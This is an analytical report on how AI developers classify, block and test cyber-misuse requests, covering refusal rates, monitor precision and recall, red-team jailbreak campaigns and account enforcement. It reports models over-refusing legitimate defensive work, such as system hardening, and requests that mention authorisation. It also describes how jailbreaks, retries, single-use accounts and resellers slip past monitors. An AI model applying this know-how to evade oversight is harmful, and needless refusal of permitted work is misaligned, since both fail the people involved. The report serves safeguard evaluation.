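Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Alongside it, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. It trained Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four classes of use.

| Class | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, developing malware | Block |
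| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit development, privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than one was given) | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
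| Benign use | Log analysis, installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection, but blocks them because they are very harmful and common in real attacks. High-risk dual use is a different category because it covers the daily work of security professionals, such as penetration testing. Whether a penetration test is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and Anthropic cannot yet check this well enough for Fable 5.

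Both companies use the term "high-risk dual use", but OpenAI keeps these capabilities available to users it trusts, while Anthropic blocks them for everyone on Fable 5 and reserves the less restricted Mythos 5 for its partners. They also classify some work differently. Anthropic considers it benign to take malware apart to see how it works, whereas OpenAI lists this among the uses for which it created its trusted access programme. If each company reported blocking 95% of high-risk requests, the two figures would therefore not measure the same thing.

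### One request under both schemes

Linder and colleagues show how a request to scan a private codebase becomes more dangerous as the user adds to it. They grade each version by how much of an attack the model would carry out. The last two columns of the table are based on the companies' published definitions, but neither company has ruled on these requests. The OWASP Top 10 is an industry list of the most critical security flaws in web applications.

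| Request | Share of an attack | OpenAI's scheme | Anthropic's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the code for syntax errors and unused imports | None or almost none | Outside the three classes | Benign |
| Scan it for OWASP Top 10 vulnerabilities | Minimal | Probably low-risk dual use | Usually low-risk dual use |
| Also write an exploit for any that turn up | Meaningful | Probably high-risk dual use | High-risk dual use |
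| Then find targets online and run the exploit against them | Full or nearly full | Harmful action | High-risk dual use, or prohibited if it involves malware or data theft |

A plain vulnerability scan is the hardest request to classify. Under OpenAI's scheme, it could move up a class if an AI agent does the research or the software is a hardened system. Under Anthropic's scheme, the class depends on what the scan finds, because Anthropic wants to block only the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. A classifier cannot determine this from the request alone, because nobody yet knows what flaws the code contains. It would have to evaluate the model's answer, which still would not show whether the user owns the code.

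### The safety margin

Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests the safety margin. A larger margin catches more harmful requests that look innocent, but it also blocks more legitimate work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

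A simple calculation shows why a developer might block requests that are almost certainly innocent. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the damage from answering a harmful one, and *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking is the better choice when the expected damage exceeds the expected cost:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a harmful answer does 99 times as much damage as a wrongful block, the developer should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Of the requests right at that threshold, 99 in 100 are innocent. In practice, developers can only guess at the chance that a request is harmful (*p*) and the damage a harmful answer would do (*H*). They can also easily set the damage from a wrongful block (*C*) too low by treating it as a mere annoyance. When the blocked user is a defender, that damage may include an attack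 the defender would otherwise have prevented.

Anthropic reduces this disruption by passing a blocked request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, and telling the user. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security, so it is weak evidence of how often the safeguards block defenders. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on basic forensics and on incident response, which Anthropic classes as benign.

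False alarms are more disruptive when the model works on its own. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that during long tasks with GPT-6 Astra, a flagged action in ChatGPT or Codex may lead to a request for the user's review, but a task that runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Developers can spare most users by applying stricter limits only to some. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

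The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a weak jailbreak may unlock only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic relied on this argument in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both. The company then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only borderline, routine defensive work.

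That conclusion is reasonable if a failure is defined by what the model adds to existing tools. But the list of classes that Anthropic published after restoring access classifies exploit development as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are meant to block whether or not another model could do the same. By that list, the exploit code was a failure. A developer should decide in advance which of these criteria defines a failure, because otherwise it can choose the more favourable one after somebody has found a jailbreak.

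### Why the line is harder to draw than in biology

OpenAI modelled its cyber monitoring on similar safeguards that developers had already built for biology. A fast classifier flags content related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then sorts it into a class. The design worked well enough for cybersecurity, but the sorting is harder there than in biology.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes blocking dual-use biology content as well as clearly harmful content, with an added safety margin. Most biologists can presumably do their jobs without the most dangerous information, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. But penetration testers are paid to break into systems, and people who repair software have to know how an attacker would exploit it. Blocking dual-use cybersecurity requests therefore takes away much of what defenders want from the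 model.

Anthropic later narrowed its margins in both fields with the release of Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users might see roughly 60% fewer for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also gives a 60% reduction in false positives for cybersecurity. The smaller reduction in cybersecurity fits the view that false alarms are harder to remove there, but it may also reflect different starting points. None of these figures shows whether more harmful requests now get through.

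Intent would be a better guide than subject matter if developers could observe it. Linder and colleagues asked three frontier models to use a set of cloud credentials to find and download files with names suggesting passwords, then delete the logs. They wrote two versions of the request that differed only in the introductory text. All three models refused one version and complied with the other. An attacker who knows this can leave out the incriminating introduction.

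Honest users may not gain anything by explaining themselves either. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them. When users stated that they had authorisation, for instance by saying they were on the defending team, the refusal rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.6% for other requests. Part of this difference could arise because users mention authorisation more often when their requests are sensitive, but the statements themselves also seem to have made refusals more likely. When the researchers removed them from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, in which false claims of authorisation are common.

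The researchers tested models from 2024 and counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so the percentages do not describe current systems. It is still hard to tell whether a user is authorized, because anyone can claim to have permission. The Frontier Model Forum calls detecting malicious intent in cybersecurity "very difficult" and suggests looking at context such as the user, the kind of target and whether the request would help with a bottleneck.

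Linder and colleagues propose judging requests by their technical content rather than the user's stated intent. They consider how much of an attack the model would perform, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. They compare two nearly identical requests for instructions on making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco Meraki network device. Both fall into the same category in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, but they rate the Cisco request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users. Their method could justify blocking the Cisco request and allowing the Windows one, but it cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker who sends the same text. To address this, they suggest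 giving verified users wider access.

### How the line can go wrong

A developer may end up defining misuse by what a classifier can recognise instead of by what causes harm. In the competition data, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing weaknesses in one's own systems), the highest rate for any task. The models refused no requests for log analysis, which shares little vocabulary with attacks. The researchers then tried to predict refusals from numerical representations of each request's meaning. These predictions scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 when they used only attack-related words and claims of authorisation. The models were apparently reacting to a general resemblance to harmful content, which defenders' requests often have. A developer can check for this problem by testing its safeguards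 on real defensive work and reporting refusals for each type of task, since a low overall rate can hide a high rate for hardening.

Even a line based on harm leaves borderline cases. OpenAI says that experts may disagree about how to label them, and lists this as a remaining risk that training can reduce but not eliminate. When red-teamers reported content they thought its monitor should have blocked, OpenAI counted a report only if two expert labellers agreed that the content broke the policy. This rule keeps weak complaints out of the results, but it also keeps contested cases from counting against the monitor. A developer should report how many contested cases there were, because the line is least clear in those cases.

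The experts who worked with Linder and colleagues mostly agreed on how much of an attack a request would complete. They disagreed more about how often legitimate users make a given request, because each judged from the organisations they had worked for. Linder and colleagues recommend using data on actual requests to judge how often legitimate users make them, and combining several experts' labels for the other judgements.

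Finally, a developer may change its policy after testing. OpenAI revised its definitions of high-risk dual use and harmful actions after the red-teaming of the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, and the published results use the earlier definitions. After such a change, the monitor is untested on anything the policy newly forbids. Some recorded failures also stop counting if the policy now allows those requests, even though the monitor is no better. To keep the evidence usable, the developer can have experts relabel the old test requests under the new policy and run the monitor on them again.

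Anthropic has also changed what it blocks. In response to the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. It narrowed the margin again in September, and it warns that its classifiers may change further as it learns from their use. The boundary between high-risk and low-risk dual use can shift even when Anthropic changes nothing. If a competitor releases a model that finds a vulnerability only Fable 5 could find before, finding that vulnerability becomes low-risk.

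## Testing refusals and classifiers

Once a developer has decided what its safeguards should block, it can collect example requests, have experts label them, and count how often the safeguards get them wrong. OpenAI did this for the two safeguards that act during a conversation with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model's trained refusals and a monitor that reads both sides. It also had red-teamers attack the monitor, which measures how hard it is to find requests that get through beyond those already collected.

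### Refusal training

To test refusals, OpenAI gives the model requests that were not in its training data and calculates the share of responses that comply with its policy. Some of the requests come from real use. Others are synthetic, and cover situations that matter to the policy but rarely occur. OpenAI picks difficult cases on purpose, such as requests that a classifier flagged, and includes longer tasks in which the model uses tools. OpenAI published these scores with GPT-5.5:

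| Test set | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from real use | 0.952 | 0.964 | 0.928 |
| Synthetic requests | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.975 |

GPT-5.5 failed to comply on 7.2% of the real requests, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. It scored slightly better than GPT-5.3-Codex on the synthetic requests, so a developer that tested only on those would have missed the decline.

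A reviewer needs separate scores for the legitimate and disallowed requests in these sets, because the averages may hide a higher failure rate on the disallowed ones. If half the requests were legitimate and the model handled all of those correctly, a score of 0.928 would mean that it failed on 14.4% of the disallowed requests.

A model that works on its own can also cause harm before it writes its final answer. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added training tasks modelled on real cybersecurity work to teach the model to act safely as well as respond safely. OpenAI now scores whole task runs from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe), averages the scores within each source of test cases, and then averages across the sources. This stops one large source from dominating the result, but the overall average can still hide a poor score on one source.

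### The two-stage monitor

OpenAI tested the monitor's two stages, the fast classifier and the slower reasoning model, separately and with two measures. Recall is the share of the content that should be flagged that the system does flag. Precision is the share of the flagged content that deserved it:

recall = caught / (caught + missed)

precision = caught / (caught + false alarms)

OpenAI tested the fast classifier on content resembling ordinary traffic, with machine-generated labels, and set it to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It tested the reasoning model on a deliberately hard test set that experts labelled by hand, including jailbreaks that got past an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The reasoning model had to identify both harmful actions and high-risk dual use.

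| Component | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Above 90% | Not published |
| Reasoning model, on user prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Reasoning model, on the model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The reasoning model would miss 112 of every 1,000 hard answers that it should have flagged, and 759 of every 1,000 that it did flag would be acceptable. OpenAI deliberately accepted more false alarms to reduce misses. The company also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both components, which presumably describes how dependably they run rather than how often they are right.

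The reasoning model reviews only content that the fast classifier flags, so the whole monitor catches less than either part does alone. If the two erred independently and the published figures applied to the same material, the monitor would catch 0.90 × 0.888, or about 80%, of prohibited answers. The real figure could be higher, because an openly malicious request is easy to recognise as cybersecurity, or lower, because attackers can disguise their requests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the two stages together, so no such estimate is needed. It also sends content to the reasoning model if any of several first-stage classifiers flags it, so an attacker has to get past all of them.

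Checking both the prompt and the answer gives the monitor two chances to catch a hard case. If the errors were independent, only about 2.5% of hard cases (22.2% × 11.2%) would pass both checks. But the same reasoning model makes both decisions, so it may well misjudge the same case twice. The share of whole conversations that get through would be more useful to a reviewer than separate figures for prompts and answers.

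### Why hard examples do not give the ordinary error rate

OpenAI chose the jailbreaks in its test set because an earlier monitor had missed them, and the borderline cases because they are hard to classify. Recall in ordinary traffic is therefore probably higher than 77.8% or 88.8%, since many harmful requests are less well disguised. The set also can't measure progress over the earlier monitor, which necessarily scored zero on the jailbreaks.

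Precision can change in the opposite direction, because it depends on how common prohibited content is. Suppose the reasoning model reads a million answers, of which 1,000 are prohibited, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. At 88.8% recall:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited answers | 888 | 112 |
| Harmless answers | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Precision is 888 out of 10,878, or about 8%. That is much lower than the 24.1% on the hard set, even though 99% of harmless answers pass. Harmless answers are so numerous that a small error rate still produces most of the alarms. These invented numbers show only that customers cannot learn from either published figure how often the monitor will interrupt legitimate work, and reviewers cannot learn what share of real attacks it stops.

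To measure how much prohibited content a monitor misses, a developer has to label a random sample of ordinary traffic, including content the monitor did not flag. If one answer in 1,000 is prohibited, experts must read about 100,000 answers to find 100 prohibited ones. A developer can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from suspicious accounts and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

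A low average success rate for jailbreaks does not rule out a method that works every time. In Anthropic's tests, the first generation of its Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier system for topics such as dangerous chemistry, reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But when Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak. The 4.4% average does not apply to an attacker who has that jailbreak, because he no longer uses the methods that fail.

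### Two red-teaming campaigns

OpenAI ran two campaigns totalling 3,526 hours against the reasoning model. The monitor was set to block any prompt or answer it classed as high-risk dual use or a harmful action.

In the first campaign, OpenAI gave red-teamers six prohibited requests and asked them to find universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that would consistently produce prohibited content on all six. GPT-5.2 Thinking graded the results. After 1,375 hours, the red-teamers had made 21 submissions, of which 6 were complete universal jailbreaks and 14 were partial ones that worked on at least four of the requests.

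In the second campaign, they looked for any prohibited content that the monitor failed to block, whether or not the method worked elsewhere. They spent 2,151 hours and submitted 279 reports. Expert labellers confirmed 132 of these as misses, or about one for every 16 hours of work. OpenAI does not give the number of attempts that the monitor blocked, so these figures don't show its error rate. The 132 cases are still useful for testing later versions.

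OpenAI concluded that the reasoning model "still requires iterative hardening" and that the results showed bypassing it required "a high level of effort". The second conclusion is hard to accept without knowing whose effort it was. OpenAI released the model, planning to fix the jailbreaks and relying partly on its other safeguards.

The campaigns also tested a different system from the one OpenAI released. They started with GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025 and ended with GPT-5.2-Codex in January 2026, and OpenAI changed the monitor's configuration several times. OpenAI expects that results with the released model, GPT-5.3-Codex, would probably not differ much. That is plausible for the monitor's classifications, but a jailbreak also has to work on the model, and a newer model may refuse different requests or give more useful answers. The monitor in the campaigns also blocked high-risk dual-use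 requests, which were allowed by default for logged-in users of the released model.

### Success within 200 attempts

Before the release, the UK's AISI also tested a model with the monitor switched on and blocking. After about 10 hours of manual work, it had a universal jailbreak that, with retries, scored 0.778 "pass@200" on a set of prohibited cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. Pass@200 is the share of requests for which at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. (The score happens to match the 77.8% recall on user prompts, but the two are unrelated.)

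For a single request, the score can be converted into a success rate per attempt. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and assume that attempts are independent. Then:

1 − (1 − *p*)^200 = 0.778

*p* = 1 − 0.222^(1/200) ≈ 0.0075

Each attempt would have about a 0.75% chance of success. An attacker would have a 7% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, but would need 133 attempts on average, and about 400 for a 95% chance. A safeguard that forces this many retries slows the attacker down and gives the developer many failed attempts to detect through account monitoring, though the attacker can automate the retries.

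The calculation treats every request as equally hard, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that three quarters of the requests succeeded on one attempt in ten and the rest almost never did. The pass@200 score could still be 0.778, but the average success rate per attempt would be about 7.5%, ten times the calculated rate. An attacker with one of the easier requests would usually succeed within a few dozen attempts, possibly before anyone reacted.

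If attempts are independent, 0.75% is the lowest average success rate compatible with the score. Extra attempts add little on requests that are almost certain to succeed, so a set of requests with different success rates needs a higher average to reach the same pass@200. A reviewer can tell these possibilities apart by asking for the results on each request and for the score at 1, 10 and 50 attempts as well as at 200.

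### Hours to a jailbreak

OpenAI's campaign found six complete jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, an average of one every 229 hours. AISI needed about 10 hours to find one. If jailbreaks turned up at random at the campaign's average rate, a team working for 10 hours would have about a 4% chance of finding one.

The two results measure slightly different things. OpenAI's red-teamers had to produce prohibited content consistently on six requests, whereas AISI's jailbreak relied on retries and left 22% of its requests unanswered after 200 retries. The campaign's average also includes time spent after the first discovery and the hours of people who found nothing. But skill probably accounts for much of the gap. OpenAI observed, though only anecdotally, that its more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks sooner and that less skilled groups spent longer and reported none.

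A developer could raise its average testing time per jailbreak by hiring less capable testers. Two hundred hours from beginners who find nothing would make the safeguard look stronger but would add almost no information about how well it resists a capable attacker. For a misuse-safeguard argument, the time the best team needs is more relevant than the average, because one capable attacker can find a jailbreak and share it with others.

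AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes measuring attacker effort more systematically. Because testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, a developer would have red-teamers estimate how much work an attacker needs to get past each one, then combine the estimates to judge how much the safeguards slow attackers down overall. Combining the estimates is the weak point of this method. If refusals take 20 hours to defeat and the monitor takes 30, an attacker might need 50 hours, or 30 if the method that defeats the monitor also defeats the refusals, or far longer if the two methods interfere with each other. At least some tests therefore have to include all the safeguards together.

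### GPT-5.5 and a fix that AISI could not verify

AISI also tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5. In six hours, its expert red-teamers developed a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited content on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including in longer tasks where the model used tools. This looks worse than the result for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the jailbreak took less work and succeeded on every request. It does not prove that the safeguards had become weaker, since AISI's testers had gained experience with OpenAI's systems since then and the requests may have been different.

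OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. The public evidence for the fix therefore comes from OpenAI. The company had also hired outside red-teamers, and it reports that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from their campaigns. It does not say whether it retested AISI's jailbreak.

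Testing whether safeguards block known jailbreaks is necessary, but the test is easy to pass because a developer can train a classifier on those exact examples. Giving AISI another six hours with the final configuration would have been more informative. If its experts had found a new jailbreak in that time, the updates would have done little more than block one method of attack.

### Thousands of hours on Fable 5

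By contrast, testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, according to Anthropic. The US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards in the weeks before the launch. CAISI later tested both the original safeguards and the revised ones that Anthropic introduced when it restored access, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", as Anthropic put it.

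"Thousands" of hours means at least 2,000. At the rate in OpenAI's campaign, one universal jailbreak every 229 hours, testers would have found almost nine on average in 2,000 hours, and the chance of finding none would have been about 0.02%. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between the two results. Finding none in 2,000 hours also gives a rough upper bound, with 95% confidence, of one per 670 hours for Fable 5, for testers of the same skill using the same methods. However, a hundred people could do 670 hours of work in a day, and many more than a hundred may try after a public launch.

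The comparison also assumes that both companies counted the same thing. OpenAI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on six chosen requests. Anthropic means a method that can "very broadly bypass the model's safeguards", which seems more demanding, so some of the jailbreaks OpenAI counted might not qualify. A company that reports only the absence of universal jailbreaks should say how many narrower ones its testers found, as OpenAI did with its 14 partial ones. The definition was disputed soon after the launch, when a hacker claimed a jailbreak and Anthropic denied that it was a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

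Anthropic has since published a draft scale that would make such results easier to compare. It grades a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- how many kinds of offensive task it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

Together these scores give a provisional level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower. The hours testers needed would affect only the fourth score, so a jailbreak that took months of specialist work could still be serious if it unlocked a wide range of expert-level attacks. If OpenAI and Anthropic both graded their findings this way, a reviewer would no longer have to work out what each means by "universal".

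Anthropic also ran its cyber capability tests on Fable 5 with the classifiers active. The model performed about as well as Opus 4.8, its fallback for blocked requests. This shows that the classifiers recognise offensive work when nobody is trying to hide it, which is useful evidence about ordinary users but little evidence about attackers who disguise their requests.

### GPT-6 Astra

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI needed stronger evidence, because it was releasing a model that it believed had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the support is a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models had written. OpenAI ran them on the models alone, without monitors, and measured how often each model refused to give unsafe help. The results for the cybersecurity prompts were:

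| Model | Refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |

The improvement is far too large to be chance, but the comparison favours Astra. OpenAI had instructed the attacker models to break earlier GPT models, so those models were likely to do badly on the resulting prompts. OpenAI had also trained Astra against some of these attackers. It took half the prompts from an attacker kept out of that training, to check that Astra could resist more than the kinds of attack it had trained on. Results for that half alone would be the fairest measure of Astra's robustness.

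OpenAI notes that some of the higher scores for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would score 100% on this test, so robustness figures are only meaningful alongside the share of legitimate requests that the same model refuses.

Real attackers can also change their approach after a refusal. OpenAI tested this with automated attackers that read the model's answers and adjusted over several turns. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. The defender's score is therefore one minus the attacker's pass@*n*, so an attacker score of 0.778 at 200 attempts gives a defender score of 0.222. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

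The gains came mainly from the model. OpenAI found that the reasoning part of Astra's monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's. OpenAI did keep a newer safeguard from GPT-5.6 Sol that scans the model's internal activity for signs that it may be about to write something harmful. When triggered, this safeguard pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether to block it.

OpenAI searched automatically for jailbreaks of the complete system. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing needed to run the model under attack. The attackers could often read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which real users cannot. Old jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws that OpenAI also used to measure Astra's ability. But the search for new methods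 found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them when it released the model. It does not say how many jailbreaks it found or how much of the search each one took, so the 200,000 GPU-hours don't show how hard they were to find.

Four private red-teaming firms also tested the system. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and some had worked with OpenAI's systems over several releases. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were stricter than those for GPT-5.3-Codex. A jailbreak had to get the model to do things that the policy forbids, and the firms then used ExploitBench to measure how much of the model's ability remained, since a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. This comes closer to measuring real danger, because prohibited text that does not work is of little use to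 an attacker. However, the zero jailbreaks for Astra and the six for GPT-5.3-Codex aren't directly comparable, because some of the six might not have met the new criteria.

The safeguards section of Astra's system card doesn't describe any government test. AISI had broken the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in hours, so a failed attempt by AISI to break Astra's safeguards would have been more persuasive than a failed attempt by even experienced firms that work for OpenAI.

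### Evidence a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should first establish who the testers were and what they could see. The reviewer can ask how many safeguards each team had broken before, how many hours it spent, and how long it took to get its first success. Finding nothing is stronger evidence when the testers could read the safeguard policies than when they had only an ordinary account, but if testers with that access do find something, an outsider might have needed much longer. The reviewer should also ask which requests the testers used, because a developer that selects six may accidentally choose ones its classifiers handle well.

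The developer should then list every difference between the configuration it tested and the one it released, including the model version, the classifier settings, the policy and the treatment of different users. Small changes can matter, as the configuration problem with GPT-5.5 showed. The simplest solution is to freeze the release configuration and repeat at least a short test on it. If the developer offers several levels of access, it needs a separate test result for each.

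The stopping rule, which determines when testing ends, is easy to overlook. Suppose that skilled testers find a jailbreak every 100 hours on average, and that a developer tests in rounds of 50 hours, fixing any jailbreaks found and stopping after the first clean round. Even if the fixes don't make the next jailbreak harder to find, each round has a 61% chance of being clean, and the developer has a 94% chance of getting a clean round within three rounds. If the developer reports only the last round, the safeguard looks far better than it is. To prevent this, the developer can set the total number of hours in advance and report the findings from every round.

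After a fix, the developer needs to replay the old jailbreaks and variations on them to check whether they still work. A team at least as skilled as the first, with at least as much time, then needs to search for new jailbreaks to see whether they have become harder to find. The developer should also rerun its tests on legitimate requests, since a fix can work by blocking more requests of every kind. The fix that Anthropic made after the Amazon report, for instance, came with more false alarms.

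## Testing account enforcement and restricted access

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex although red-teamers had found universal jailbreaks for its monitor. It reasoned in part that it could still detect people who jailbreak the model and restrict or ban them. OpenAI also requires some users to prove who they are to keep access to the riskier capabilities. These measures can let some harmful requests through, as long as account enforcement ends misuse before it causes severe damage and restricted access keeps attackers from getting an account with those capabilities.

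Developers have published less evidence for account enforcement and restricted access than for classifiers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives error rates for the monitor, but describes only the procedure for account enforcement and identity checks.

### From a flag to a ban

For Codex, the procedure has four steps:

1. **Flag.** The monitor's reasoning model classifies something in a session as high-risk dual use or a harmful action.
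2. **Strikes.** OpenAI adds up the risk from each account over time.
3. **Review.** Automated analysis examines the flagged sessions more closely, and human experts look at certain high-risk cases. They consider how much harm the account's activity could do and what the user seems to intend.
4. **Action.** OpenAI may warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban it.

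OpenAI allows much high-risk dual-use work, so a flag does not prove wrongdoing. The company may act against such work when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern escalating towards harm. For example, a user might ask for a vulnerability scan on Monday, an exploit on Tuesday and a list of other companies' servers on Wednesday. OpenAI does not publish how many strikes lead to each penalty, and the thresholds differ between products.

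Account enforcement depends on flags from the reasoning model that monitors for prohibited content. The red-teamers' universal jailbreaks got such content past that model, so a successful jailbreak may also hide the session from account enforcement. OpenAI would then need other evidence to catch the user, such as failed attempts, other sessions or a report from a victim. A developer therefore should not treat the monitor and account enforcement as independent barriers and multiply their failure rates.

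### The review load

The monitor's false alarms also take up reviewers' time. Suppose users run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and the monitor catches 77.8% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The 77.8% is the monitor's recall on hard prompts, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 78 | 22 |
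| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

Only one flagged session in 65 is malicious. At ten minutes per session, reading them all would take about 850 hours, or 35 working days for three reviewers working eight hours a day. If they read the sessions in random order, they would take about three and a half weeks on average to reach a given malicious session. OpenAI recognises this delay as a remaining risk and calls it a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem.

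Catching every malicious session would add only 22 sessions to the review workload, while halving the rate of false flags would remove 2,500. A developer can also have software sort the flagged sessions before people see them. If the software discarded 90% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones, reviewers would have about 570 sessions to read, and one in eight would be malicious. The software would also discard eight malicious sessions that the monitor had caught.

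### Why repeated misuse is easier to detect

Reviewers can also look at accounts instead of single sessions. Keep the same rates and suppose that every account runs ten sessions, so that ten accounts produce all the malicious ones. The developer reviews only accounts with at least two flags. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that a harmless account qualifies is:

1 − 0.995^10 − 10 × 0.005 × 0.995^9 ≈ 0.0011

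About 110 of the 99,990 harmless accounts and almost certainly all ten malicious ones would qualify, so about one in every 12 accounts reviewed would be malicious.

In practice, false flags are less evenly spread. A penetration tester may set off the monitor every day, and if all 5,000 false flags came from 500 such people, all 500 would still meet the two-flag rule. OpenAI acknowledges that account enforcement is a "relatively coarse-grained tool" for this reason, and it launched its trusted access programme on the same day as the model.

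Retries expose an attacker in the same way. The jailbreak that AISI found for GPT-5.3-Codex would need 133 attempts per request on average, if every attempt were equally likely to succeed. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of raising a flag, 133 attempts would raise six or seven flags on average, with about a 0.1% chance of raising none. But a program that tries once every ten seconds finishes 133 attempts in 22 minutes. An automatic restriction could take effect in that time, but a human review probably could not.

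### New accounts, resellers and missing records

An attacker can defeat the two-flag rule by using each account only once. If the 100 malicious sessions were spread over 100 new accounts, 78 accounts would have one flag each and none would reach reviewers. The developer would have to connect the accounts through something they share, such as a payment card, a device or unusually similar prompts.

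Resellers create a different problem because many people can use the model through one customer's account. OpenAI lets companies that build on its API attach a safety identifier to each end user's requests, so OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole company. If a company leaves the identifier out, OpenAI may have to choose between restricting all of that company's users and taking no action against the attacker. A dishonest reseller could also give the same person a new identifier every day.

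The problem grew in August 2026, when OpenAI let approved security companies build its cyber models into their own products and managed services. These companies include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that they can offer the models to their clients. OpenAI can vet CrowdStrike, for example, without knowing who CrowdStrike's clients are, so a safeguard argument also needs evidence about how each partner vets its clients.

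Enforcement also needs records. A classifier can block a request even if the developer deletes the text right away, but reviewers cannot reread a deleted session or compare it with later ones. Records matter most when an attacker splits a campaign into small, innocent-looking steps, which OpenAI calls "mosaic decomposition" and describes as an under-studied risk.

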